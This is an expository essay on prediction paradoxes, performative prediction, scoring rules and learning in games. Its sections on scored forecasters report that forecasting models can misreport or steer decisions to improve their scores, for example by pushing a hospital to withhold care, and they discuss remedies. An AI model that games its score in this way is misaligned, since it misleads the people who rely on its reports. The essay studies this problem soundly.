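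In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) uses a row of five dominoes to show that a predictor can be unable to announce a correct forecast even when it has all the information it needs and nothing is random. The first domino falls and knocks over the next, and so on down the row. A heavy block can go in either of two slots near the last domino. In one slot it props the domino up, and in the other the domino falls. The predictor knows all this, but it has to announce its forecast by placing the block. To announce "it will fall", it must put the block in the slot that props the domino up, and to announce "it will stand", it must use the slot that lets the domino fall. Either forecast will therefore be wrong.

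Syrakos also gives an algebraic version. Suppose that someone solving the trivial equation x = 1 must report the answer by adding it to the right-hand side, so that reporting x_p changes the equation to x = 1 + x_p. The report is correct only if x_p = x, which would require 0 = 1. In the terms used earlier, the reaction function has no fixed point. Syrakos concludes that the laws make the predictor's task in the box impossible, and that the impossibility looks mysterious because one of the moves is called a "prediction". On this view, the box reveals nothing strange about determinism.

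Putting the predictor inside the system does not change this. A computer in a sealed room with the dominoes could simulate everything in the room, including itself, and then move the block with a mechanical arm. When the simulation reaches the moment the arm moves, the computer needs a forecast it has not yet produced. Whether it tries assuming that the domino will fall or that it will stand, the simulation ends with the opposite outcome. The computer can keep correcting itself forever without settling on an answer.

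Victor Gijsbers, in a 2021 article, connects the box with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write another that used it and did the opposite of whatever it predicted. Dorst and Syrakos report that Gijsbers thinks this similarity helps explain how a deterministic system can be unpredictable. Syrakos objects that the halting problem concerns an unlimited future, whereas the box lights a lamp at a known time, and a simulation can show what a program will do in its first trillion steps. This is a fair point about Turing's result, but the similarity does not depend on an unlimited future. The two computers with deadlines had the same structure, and the predictor failed on a finite calculation whenever the avoider had enough extra steps.

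### Does the box favour a view of the laws of nature?

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst thinks that Ismael's account leaves something unexplained. The account implies that the predictor cannot know the complete state of the universe, but the predictor might still guess it correctly. Under some possible laws of physics, the complete state would also be within reach. Dorst imagines a world that is a finite grid of cells, with labelled edges and simple rules for which cells are occupied at the next moment. An inhabitant might survey the whole grid. If a predictor guesses both the laws and a past state of the universe, calculates the consequences, and enters the result into the box, one of its guesses must have been wrong. Dorst finds this puzzling because the predictor could apparently have guessed both correctly.

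Dorst argues that the puzzle disappears on a Humean view, which takes the laws of nature to be summaries of the patterns in everything that ever happens. On the rival view, the laws are already part of the world and produce or constrain what happens next. If laws are summaries, they depend partly on the prediction and on which lamp lights. A predictor that derives "red" from its supposed laws, and so causes the green lamp to light, has helped to make those laws false. Dorst compares the predictor to someone who must name a tune by playing a note on the piano, when that note becomes part of the tune and changes which tune it is.

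Ismael proposed a Humean solution in an earlier book, *How Physics Makes Us Free*, but later gave it up for the account above. Dorst acknowledges that the Humean solution has a considerable drawback. It requires the laws to be unsettled when the predictor makes its guess, so there can be no facts yet about the future. That view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity, which provides no universal present dividing past from future. Dorst also concedes that the predictor's failure may need no explanation beyond the logical impossibility of success, and claims only that we should prefer a further explanation if one is available.

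One explanation does not depend on what laws are. A predictor inside the universe is part of the state it has guessed, so to calculate the consequences it must calculate its own prediction, and it gets stuck where Syrakos's computer did. Even if it had a shortcut around this calculation, it would have to predict "red" or "green", and either would be wrong. Dorst suggests that a predictor unable to do the calculation might guess its result. But that would be a guess about which lamp will light, and he agrees that there is no mystery about why such a guess must fail. The box therefore seems to give little support to the Humean view.

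### A sequence built to defeat its predictor

The box acts once, but an agent can defy a predictor indefinitely. If the predictor is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and forecasts the next bit, the agent makes each new bit the opposite of the forecast. This diagonal construction needs no random choices and works against every program that always produces a forecast.

Here are the first five bits for a predictor that forecasts the more common bit so far, or 0 if tied.

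| Step | Bits so far | Forecast | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence starts 10101 and alternates forever. The majority rule gets every bit wrong, although the pattern is obvious. A predictor that starts with 1 and then always forecasts a change would get every bit right.

An equally simple sequence defeats this alternation rule. The rule forecasts 1, so the first bit is 0. It then forecasts a change to 1, so the second bit is also 0, and the result is 00000. The majority rule would have predicted that sequence perfectly.

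Suppose we combine the two rules by following whichever has made fewer errors so far, and the majority rule if they are tied. The combined predictor makes one error on 10101 and none on 00000. Against an opponent that does the opposite of each forecast, it predicts 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the opponent produces 11000. Combining the rules removes their two weaknesses, but the new predictor is wrong on every digit of 11000, a sequence that takes longer to describe than the other two.

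Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument in 1963 to criticise Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to give a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam thought that a good method of induction should be computable and should eventually learn to predict any computable pattern in the data. No method can meet both conditions. Given any computable method, we can run it at each step and choose as the next bit one to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, because this procedure is a program that generates it, but the method never learns to predict it.

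Other methods can learn the sequence. Anyone with a copy of the predictor can run it, reverse its forecasts, and get every bit right. Putnam's argument therefore shows that every computable predictor misses some pattern that another computable predictor would catch, but it does not produce a sequence that is unpredictable to everyone.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction avoids the problem by using a predictor that no computer can run exactly. This predictor weighs every program that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight, and can learn any computable sequence. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether some simple computable method could do nearly as well. Legg measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and asked how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence up to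 a given complexity. Here, learning a sequence means making only finitely many errors on it.

The diagonal construction gives a lower limit. Suppose that the shortest program for a predictor is K bits long. A program for the sequence that defeats it consists of those K bits plus some fixed instructions for running the predictor and reversing its forecasts, say c bits. The sequence therefore has a complexity of at most K + c. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must lie beyond n, so

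K + c > n, or K > n − c

The constant c is the same for every predictor, so the predictor's complexity must rise at least in step with n.

Predictors this powerful do exist. There are at most 2,047 programs of up to ten bits, for example, so they generate at most 2,047 sequences. A predictor could contain a list of those sequences and follow the first one that agrees with the data so far. Each error would eliminate at least one sequence, so the errors would eventually stop. But the predictor has to contain the list, and no short general principle can replace it for every n.

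The driver can defy the passenger forever with a program only slightly longer than the one he uses to predict her. But her program must run his at every fork and finish before she has to turn, so she still needs more computing time than he does.

Legg also found that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the design of powerful predictors. Some algorithms can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity, but beyond a moderate level of complexity, mathematicians working from a fixed set of axioms cannot prove this of any particular algorithm.

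## When a published prediction defeats or fulfils itself

Every morning a radio station announces the probability of a traffic jam on the bridge into town. Listeners who hear a high figure take the ferry or leave later, which makes a jam less likely. If the station announces the probability that would have been right had it kept quiet, the figure will be too high. Unlike the driver's passenger, who had to name one of two roads, the station can allow for the reaction and announce a figure that will be right once listeners have reacted.

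### The results of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, called a prediction private if it has no influence on events and public if it can change them, and asked when a public prediction would still come true. Herbert Simon took up the same question for elections that year. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and mentions that Simon had learned of it from Friedrich Hayek.

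They answered that at least one public forecast is correct whenever the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the result only slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the drawing Simon used to show this when the forecast is a single number, such as a candidate's share of the vote.

On a square graph, the horizontal axis shows the candidate's forecast share, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the vertical axis shows the share the candidate actually gets. A dot on the left edge marks the result after a forecast of 0, and a dot on the right edge marks the result after a forecast of 100. The result equals the forecast everywhere on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The left dot cannot lie below the diagonal, because nobody gets less than 0 per cent, and the right dot cannot lie above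 it, because nobody gets more than 100. Any unbroken line joining the dots must therefore touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point is correct.

With three candidates, a forecast consists of three vote shares that add up to 100%, so a line in a square can no longer represent the reaction. The possible forecasts form a solid triangle. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, if a continuous function sends every point of this triangle to a point in the same triangle, at least one point stays where it was.

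Votes come in whole numbers, so no actual reaction function is strictly continuous. But if raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will still be right to within one vote.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but does not show how to find it. To calculate it, a pollster would need to know how people would vote if no forecast appeared and how they would respond to each figure she might publish.

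### Jumps and determined defiers

Scriven objected that an electorate's reaction may change abruptly as the forecast rises. Suppose that 54 per cent of voters intend to re-elect a mayor. These include 6 per cent of all voters who want to show her support but don't want her to win, and who will desert her if a forecast puts her above 50 per cent. She gets 48 per cent if the forecast is above 50 and 54 per cent otherwise, so no forecast is correct. If only 3 per cent would desert, a forecast of 51 would be correct, because she would still have a majority without them.

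Scriven thought the vote could plausibly jump at a forecast of 50 per cent, because the predicted winner changes there. He also thought that a bandwagon effect, in which voters join the side they expect to win, could remove the correct forecast in the same way. This second claim seems to be mistaken. Suppose that 46 per cent back the mayor and another 6 per cent will join them once a forecast puts her ahead. Forecasts of 46 and 52 per cent are then both correct. In Simon's square, the line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal unless it jumps down across it. A bandwagon effect makes the line jump up, so it cannot remove every correct forecast.

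A downward jump can also disappear when voters differ from one another. If the 6 per cent desert the mayor gradually as the forecast rises from 50 to 56 per cent, instead of all at once, a forecast of 52 per cent is correct, because at that point she has lost two of her 54 points.

In Scriven's other objection, a single voter is enough to defeat the forecast. He pointed out that Simon's forecaster succeeds by knowing how the electorate would have voted without a forecast and what its reaction function is, neither of which the electorate knows. He thought a rich contrapredictive agent could find out both, repeating the poll herself if bribery failed. Suppose the forecast is 5,200 votes out of 10,000. If she works out that everyone else will supply 5,199, she withholds her vote, and if they will supply 5,200, she adds it. She can do the same with any other exact figure, so no exact figure is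 correct. A forecast of "52 per cent" is much safer, since she would have to change dozens of votes to make it wrong after rounding.

Ordinary voters are in a weaker position. Knowing that the pollster has adjusted her figure for their reaction gives them no reason to ignore the figure, because the adjustment already accounts for how many will ignore it.

Economists have disagreed about how far the positive result extends. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that for most self-defeating public predictions of social events, at least one correct prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had studied a model of people trading under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Jordan's finding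 is harder to dismiss than Scriven's mayor example because it doesn't require voters with unusual motives.

### Rising and falling reactions

The reaction function rises when a higher forecast makes the event more likely, as with a self-fulfilling forecast, and falls when it makes the event less likely, as with a self-defeating one.

A continuous decreasing function has exactly one fixed point. Simon's argument shows that it has at least one. It can't have two, because any forecast above a fixed point produces a result below that point.

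A rising function can have several. The rumour about Merton's bank had two fixed points when the only forecasts were "it will fail" and "it will stand". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, which its readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

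f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper can correctly announce any of these. If it announces 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.476, and if it announces 0.7, the probability is 0.718. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, its forecasts will converge down to 0.1 from any start between 0.1 and 0.6, and up to 0.9 from any start between 0.6 and 0.9, so 0.1 and 0.9 are attracting fixed points and 0.6 is a repelling one.

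A rising function need not have more than one fixed point. A commenter on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests perhaps reserving "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases with at least two fixed points, or near-fixed points, and adds that a single fixed point is probably safer.

A continuous function can have several separate fixed points only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere. In an election, this means that raising the forecast by one point must, over some range, raise the candidate's share by more than one point. Besco (2016) found that support rises with a candidate's standing in the polls, in a survey experiment with a national sample of American citizens. Partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind, especially if they often discussed their vote with other people. They may be reluctant to tell friends that they are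 backing a loser. This finding does not establish that an election could settle at two different results, which depends on how steeply support rises with the forecast. The participants were also answering a survey, and a partisan who deserts a candidate there may still vote for her in the election.

### Revising a forecast until it comes true

The radio station could also look for its fixed point by trial and error. Suppose that when it announces a probability p, the actual probability of a jam is

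f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

A forecast of 0 leads to a jam 90% of the time, and a forecast of 1 leads to a jam 40% of the time. The correct forecast satisfies p = 0.9 − 0.5p, so p = 0.6.

The station doesn't know this formula. It starts with a forecast of 0.9 and keeps announcing it until it has seen how often jams follow. Jams occur 45 per cent of the time, so it switches to 0.45. Jams then become more common, so it raises its forecast to 0.675, then lowers it to 0.5625. Each forecast is half as far from 0.6 as the one before, and on the opposite side.

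The slope of the function, −0.5, explains this. A straight line with slope s and fixed point p* can be written as

f(p) = p* + s(p − p*)

so each revision multiplies the distance from the fixed point by s. If s lies between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks. At −1 the forecast swings between the same two values forever. With a slope steeper than −1, the swings grow.

The table compares the station's revisions with those for a more excitable audience. For that audience f(p) = 1.5 − 1.5p, capped at 1. The fixed point is still 0.6, and the first forecast is very close to it.

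| Forecast | Slope −0.5 | Slope −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | 0.620 |
| Second | 0.450 | 0.570 |
| Third | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Fourth | 0.563 | 0.533 |
| Fifth | 0.619 | 0.701 |
| Sixth | 0.591 | 0.448 |

From the ninth forecast on, the right-hand column alternates between 1 and 0. Each time, the opposite happens, with a clear bridge after the station says a jam is certain and a jam after it says the bridge will be clear. A forecast of 0.6 would have been correct every time.

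The station can reach a repelling fixed point of this kind by revising more cautiously. Suppose it moves its forecast only halfway to the latest result. A forecast of 0.62 leads to jams 57 per cent of the time, so the next forecast is 0.595. The distance from 0.6 has fallen from 0.02 to 0.005, and each further revision will divide it by four again. Caution doesn't help the bank reach its repelling fixed point, because the result is always on the same side of 0.6 as the forecast and further away. Even a small revision towards the result therefore increases the forecast's distance from 0.6.

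### What a scored forecaster reports

So far the station has wanted only to be right. Suppose instead that its owner pays it by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports most highly when the report doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error is a common one. Count a jam as 1 and no jam as 0, subtract the forecast, square the difference, and treat the result as a penalty. The average penalty for announcing p is

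f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term on the right-hand side is the penalty for inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable jams are and is largest when f(p) is one half. If the forecast had no influence on jams, the station could not change the second term and would minimise the first by forecasting honestly.

At the fixed point of 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is 0.6 × 0.4, so the penalty is 0.24. If the station announces 0.575 instead, the actual probability of a jam rises to 0.6125. The first term rises to 0.0014 because the forecast is now inaccurate, but the second falls to 0.2373 because jams are slightly more predictable. The total is just under 0.2388. This is the lowest possible penalty, because for f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p the derivative of the penalty is 4p − 2.3, which is zero at p = 0.575.

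Near the fixed point, the cost of inaccuracy grows with the square of the departure, while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to it. Some small departure therefore almost always pays. Under squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' general condition for the best report, when that report isn't 0 or 1, becomes

p − f(p) = s(p − 1/2)

where s is the slope of f at p. The report is therefore honest only if the slope is zero or the report is one half. For the station, both sides come to −0.0375.

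Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest report scores best when reports have no influence. For any such rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that number as its only fixed point but gives a different report a better score. They also show that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that a fixed point between 0 and 1 gives the best score is zero.

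The station's misreport is small because it can make jams more likely only by announcing a lower figure, which takes the forecast further from the truth. If the reaction function is increasing instead, a higher forecast also raises the probability of a jam, so the same manipulation adds less error. For example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p also has its only fixed point at 0.6, but the best report is now 1. The actual probability is then 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 0.6.

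Squared error gives an even worse result for the newspaper and the bank. The expected penalty is 0.09 at both fixed points, 0.1 and 0.9, so the newspaper has no reason under this rule to prefer a bank that will probably stand to one that will probably fail. If the newspaper considers every possible report, it does best to announce that a run is certain. This makes a run 94.6 per cent likely and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best low figure.

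Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), which heads the list of posts in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, is a short story about this worry. The staff of a company argue over what their prediction machine will do. An intern points out that several different predictions might each come true if the machine made them, so it will have to choose between them somehow. A mathematician answers that a machine which only adjusts its outputs towards what has already happened need not choose at all and may go round in circles. In the bank example, both have a point. A newspaper that revises its forecasts ends up at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where it happened to start, while one that maximises its score causes a run. (Some agent designs do search for the fixed points and select one.)

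Several remedies are possible when the forecast has only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best report as close to the truth as the designer likes, if she knows a bound on the slope of the reaction function. These rules reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near two thirds but only a few cents for precision near one half. The paper proves that every rule this accurate has the same defect. If more than one fixed point exists, the rules also make the forecaster prefer the highest or the lowest.

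With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only the slope limit. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes and calculated the best report under a squared-error rule, completing 948 of the runs. On average, the best report was a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point. Because the functions were random rather than taken from real forecasting problems, the results show that substantial errors are possible but give little evidence of how often they occur.

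Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, take a different approach and remove the unpredictability from the penalty. The owner can estimate it if the station announces the same figure p on several mornings. Let m be the fraction of n mornings with a jam. The station then pays

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

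If it announces 0.6 on two mornings, the probability of a jam each morning is also 0.6. It pays 0.36 if there are no jams (probability 0.16), −0.24 if there is one (0.48) and 0.16 if there are two (0.36), so the average payment is exactly zero. If it announces 0.575, the average is 0.0014, which is the inaccuracy term alone, so honesty is now best. However, the owner needs at least two mornings under the same forecast, so this method cannot be used for a single election.

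### Forecasts of what each decision would lead to

No payment scheme can produce a correct forecast when every possible forecast would make itself wrong. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast of 90 per cent leads to extra care, so the actual risk is 20 per cent, while a forecast of 20 per cent leads to ordinary care, so the actual risk is 90 per cent. If the hospital retrains its model on the results, the forecasts will move back and forth across the threshold.

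If the hospital instead finds the forecast with the best score, it gets exactly 70 per cent. This is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, so it is the closest the forecaster can get to the 90 per cent who die without it. Under squared error its average penalty is 0.2² + 0.09, or 0.13, whereas the average penalty for any forecast above 70 per cent is more than 0.41. Using the best-scoring forecast therefore means that the hospital withholds extra care from patients who would benefit greatly from it.

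The hospital could avoid the problem by asking how likely the patient is to die with extra care and how likely without it. The answer, 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without, is correct whatever the hospital decides. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example with an epidemic. A forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few leads it to do nothing, so infections spread. Both forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct in either case. Forecasting the outcome under each decision works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. They also prove a converse, that if the forecaster knows which variables can influence which, but not the size or direction of those influences,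 a correct forecast is guaranteed only when conditioning on the decision blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new reason to lie. If she forecasts honestly, the hospital gives extra care, 20 per cent of the patients die, and her average penalty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If she claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent, the hospital withholds it. Her honest forecast of 90 per cent for ordinary care then earns an average penalty of only 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and nobody tests her claim about extra care.

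Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot always keep a forecaster honest. In their proof, the decision maker responds to any nearly correct forecast by choosing the option whose outcome is harder to predict, so the forecaster always scores better by misleading him. A decision maker who wants the best outcome and can put a value on it can instead pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, plus a bonus for accuracy, which must be small. If each survival is worth 1, extra care is worth 0.8 to the hospital on average and ordinary care 0.1. A bonus that always stays below the difference of 0.7 can't make it worthwhile for the forecaster to steer the hospital away from extra care.

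Hudson's solution avoids putting a value on outcomes. The hospital consults two forecasters and pays each the other's penalty minus her own. For each option, it uses the more favourable forecast. If both are honest, their penalties are equal and each receives nothing. If one falsely claims that 95 per cent would die with extra care, the hospital still uses the other's forecast of 20 per cent and gives the care, and the liar loses 0.75², or 0.5625, on average. If both make the false claim, the hospital withholds extra care and each again receives nothing, but either could gain 0.5625 by telling the truth instead. Neither profits from steering the hospital towards a more predictable option, because her rival's score would improve as much as hers.

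Hudson's theorem assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities, so the scheme may be less robust in a real hospital. In a toy environment, models trained on the difference in scores did not learn to steer the decision. This training also removed steering from models that had already learned it, faster than training that only took away the incentive.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues extended these questions in 2020 from single forecasts to whole predictive models, and called the subject performative prediction. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan affects who repays, and so affects the data on which it will train the next version. If θ stands for the model's parameters, z for a piece of data, D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error, then a model θ_S is performatively stable if

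θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ_S)

Here the data stay fixed while the bank compares models, so a stable model is one that retraining would leave unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises the average error when the data change with the model, so that z comes from D(θ). For the radio station under squared error, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal one is 0.575. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. They therefore suggest training forecasting systems towards stability when the goal is honest reports.

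*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) states the convergence condition from the 2020 paper in terms of a number L, which measures the strength of the feedback. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if L is below 1, but more slowly the closer L is to 1. For the station, L is the size of the slope, 0.5, so each revision halves the distance from the fixed point. With a slope of −0.95, halving that distance would take about 14 revisions. L also determines whether a forecaster can attach a valid margin of error to her predictions after the system has settled.

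A bank sees only the reactions of applicants who come back, not the whole population's reaction at once. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining on such samples still converges under assumptions similar to those made in 2020. If the error function isn't convex (bowl-shaped), retraining is only guaranteed to find a model that small adjustments would hardly improve.

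The condition on L excludes jumps, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps are common in practice, because decision makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo recently handled jumps by letting the forecaster vary her model at random. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their result as requiring no assumption about how smoothly or strongly the data respond. The remaining instability after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Because each release of a model can affect people, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for reaching approximate stability with few releases.

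Stability and accurate averages do not guarantee low error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that a predictor can be calibrated, with forecasts that match observed frequencies even within many subgroups, and still have the highest possible average error when its influence on events is taken into account.

In the intensive care unit, a stable mixture of predictions can still leave many avoidable deaths. Suppose a model gives five of every seven patients a 70 per cent risk of death and the other two a risk just above that. The five get ordinary care and on average 4.5 of them die, while the two get extra care and on average 0.4 of them die. The total is 4.9 deaths among seven patients, or 70 per cent, as forecast, so retraining on these records would barely change the model. Yet each patient's risk was 90 per cent with ordinary care and 20 per cent with extra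 care, so giving all seven extra care would have reduced the expected deaths to 1.4.

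## Repeated play against a predictor that learns

Suppose the driver takes the same passenger home every evening. He now writes his forecast, "A" or "B" for the two roads, on a slip of paper before the fork and shows it to her only after she has turned. The roads are equally good, and she only wants the slip to be wrong.

At first he writes down whichever road she has taken more often, or A if there is a tie. She knows his rule, so she works out his forecast and takes the other road. She takes B, A, B, A and wins all four evenings. Defying a majority rule produced the same alternation with 0s and 1s.

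On the fifth evening, the passenger changes his method. The driver took A yesterday, and the last time she took A before that, she took B the next evening, so he writes "B". Using his old method, she counts two trips on each road, expects him to write "A", and takes B. On the sixth evening the new method gives A, which is right again, and he will be right every evening until she notices the change.

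Suppose she notices his new method on the seventh evening and starts defying it. From then on he is wrong every time, and she takes roads A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A. But a passenger who looks back two evenings instead of one will soon predict this sequence perfectly.

A fixed rule for breaking patterns is itself a pattern. Like the diagonal construction, it defeats one particular predictor, but any other predictor that works out the rule can predict what the driver will do.

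### Matching pennies

Each evening is a round of matching pennies, with the passenger as the player who wants the coins to match. Suppose the driver takes road A with probability p, whatever happened on earlier evenings. If the passenger knows p, he writes the more likely road, so at p = 0.6 he is right 60 per cent of the time. Knowing her strategy gives him no advantage only when p = 1/2. Likewise, if he writes "A" at random on 60 per cent of evenings, she can take B every time and win 60 per cent. The game therefore has one Nash equilibrium, in which each of them chooses A at random with probability 1/2.

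Neither player can gain by leaving the equilibrium, because every strategy wins half the time against a fair coin. If the passenger tosses a coin to decide what to write, the driver wins half the time even if she alternates or takes A every evening, so she loses nothing by leaving the equilibrium as long as he keeps tossing. But he may notice her pattern and use it to predict her instead.

The driver won every evening against the passenger who counted her trips, but she would have won only half of them by flipping a coin. Flipping a coin protects her from a passenger who may be cleverer than she is, but it is a poor choice against one whose rule she knows.

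Equilibrium play has two testable consequences. First, each of a player's actions must win equally often, since otherwise she would do better to use one of them more. Second, her choices must be independent of earlier rounds. A driver who alternates between two roads takes each one half the time, but she fails the second test because each choice determines the next.

### Fictitious play

The passenger's first rule is one player's side of a learning process that economists call fictitious play. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) traces it to G. W. Brown, who proposed it in 1949 as a computer algorithm for finding equilibria. Each player assumes that the other chooses at random with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from the other's past actions, and plays the best reply to them. In the opening run, the driver reasoned about the passenger's rule instead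 of counting his slips, so she was not using fictitious play.

Suppose she counts too. Each evening he writes the road she has taken more often, and she avoids the road he has written more often. Both treat a tie as if A were ahead. On the first evening he writes "A" and she takes B. She takes B for two more evenings, because "A" is still ahead or level on his slips, and he is right both times. She then takes A seven times, B eleven times, and A fifteen times, and each later run is four evenings longer than the one before. She wins the first evening, he wins the next two, she wins the next three, he wins the next four, and so on.

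After 100 runs, or 20,100 evenings, she has taken A on 50.5 per cent of evenings and won on 49.75 per cent. Both figures are close to equilibrium, but the latest run lasted 399 evenings. A passenger who predicted each evening that she would take the same road as the day before would have been wrong only about 100 times.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies under fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They may not converge in other games, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which they never do.

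Convergence can also be extremely slow. A common measure of the distance from equilibrium is the total the two players could gain by making the best reply to each other's past frequencies. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after t rounds this distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, which is the rate in the driver's case. Wang disproved the conjecture in 2025 with a game of ten actions in which the distance shrinks only like t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed a game for every integer k ≥ 2 in which it shrinks like t^(−1/k). Halving the distance takes four times as many rounds when k is 2, and 256 times as many when k is 8, in a game with 76 actions.

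### Predictors that randomise

As Thomas Cover pointed out in 1965, the diagonal construction can make any deterministic predictor wrong in every round. The passenger therefore cannot protect himself just by changing his rule.

The predictor can remove this danger by tossing a coin to choose each prediction. If the driver cannot see the result before she turns, no sequence of turns can bring his average success rate below one half. The prediction must stay secret until then, because a driver who saw it could defy it however he had chosen it. Like her coin, his has a drawback, since it also keeps him from exploiting her habits.

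He can get most of both advantages by randomising in a way that responds to her record. The usual measure of his performance is regret, which *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) defines as how far a learner's total payoff falls short of that of the best fixed action in hindsight. After 100 evenings of alternation, a passenger who had written "A" every time would have been right 50 times. The counting rule was never right, so its regret is 50. A no-regret method is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

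A well-known example is multiplicative weights. The passenger gives each road a weight and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. After each evening he multiplies the weights by factors that are larger for the road that would have earned more. If he chooses the factors well, his expected number of successes over n evenings falls short of the better constant guess by at most

√(n ln 2 / 2)

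which is about 19 for 1,000 evenings.

If the driver alternates, "always A" is right only half the time, so matching a constant guess is a modest aim. But the passenger can give weights to methods of prediction instead of to roads. Suppose he has eight methods, including the counting rule, one that looks back one evening and one that looks back two. Over n evenings, he can expect to make at most √(n ln 8 / 2) fewer correct predictions than the best of them, or about 32 fewer in 1,000 evenings. If the driver settles into either of the patterns she used earlier, he will be right more than 950 times on average, even if he doesn't know in advance which pattern to expect. If she tosses a coin each evening, every method has an even chance of being right, so he can expect to be right only half the time.

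*A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series* (2008) uses related ideas to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. If each digit depends partly on chance and partly on a fixed number of earlier digits, the paper's predictor does nearly as well as possible without being given that number.

### When both players avoid regret

If both players in a zero-sum game use no-regret methods, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Their current strategies may not.

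Suppose the driver and the passenger both use multiplicative weights, and each responds to the other's current probabilities. A win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and each round a road's weight is multiplied by e raised to one tenth of its expected payoff. She starts with a 60 per cent chance of taking A, and he starts at 50 per cent. Because she favours A, he shifts towards A. A then becomes worse for her than B, so she shifts towards B, and he follows. After about 63 rounds she favours A again, but with a probability of about 63 per cent. After another cycle it is about 68 per cent. Her average probability of taking A stays near one half, while her current probability swings further from one half with each cycle.

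In replicator dynamics, a smooth version of this process, the swings neither grow nor die away. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) notes that in matching pennies the averages converge while the strategies keep circling.

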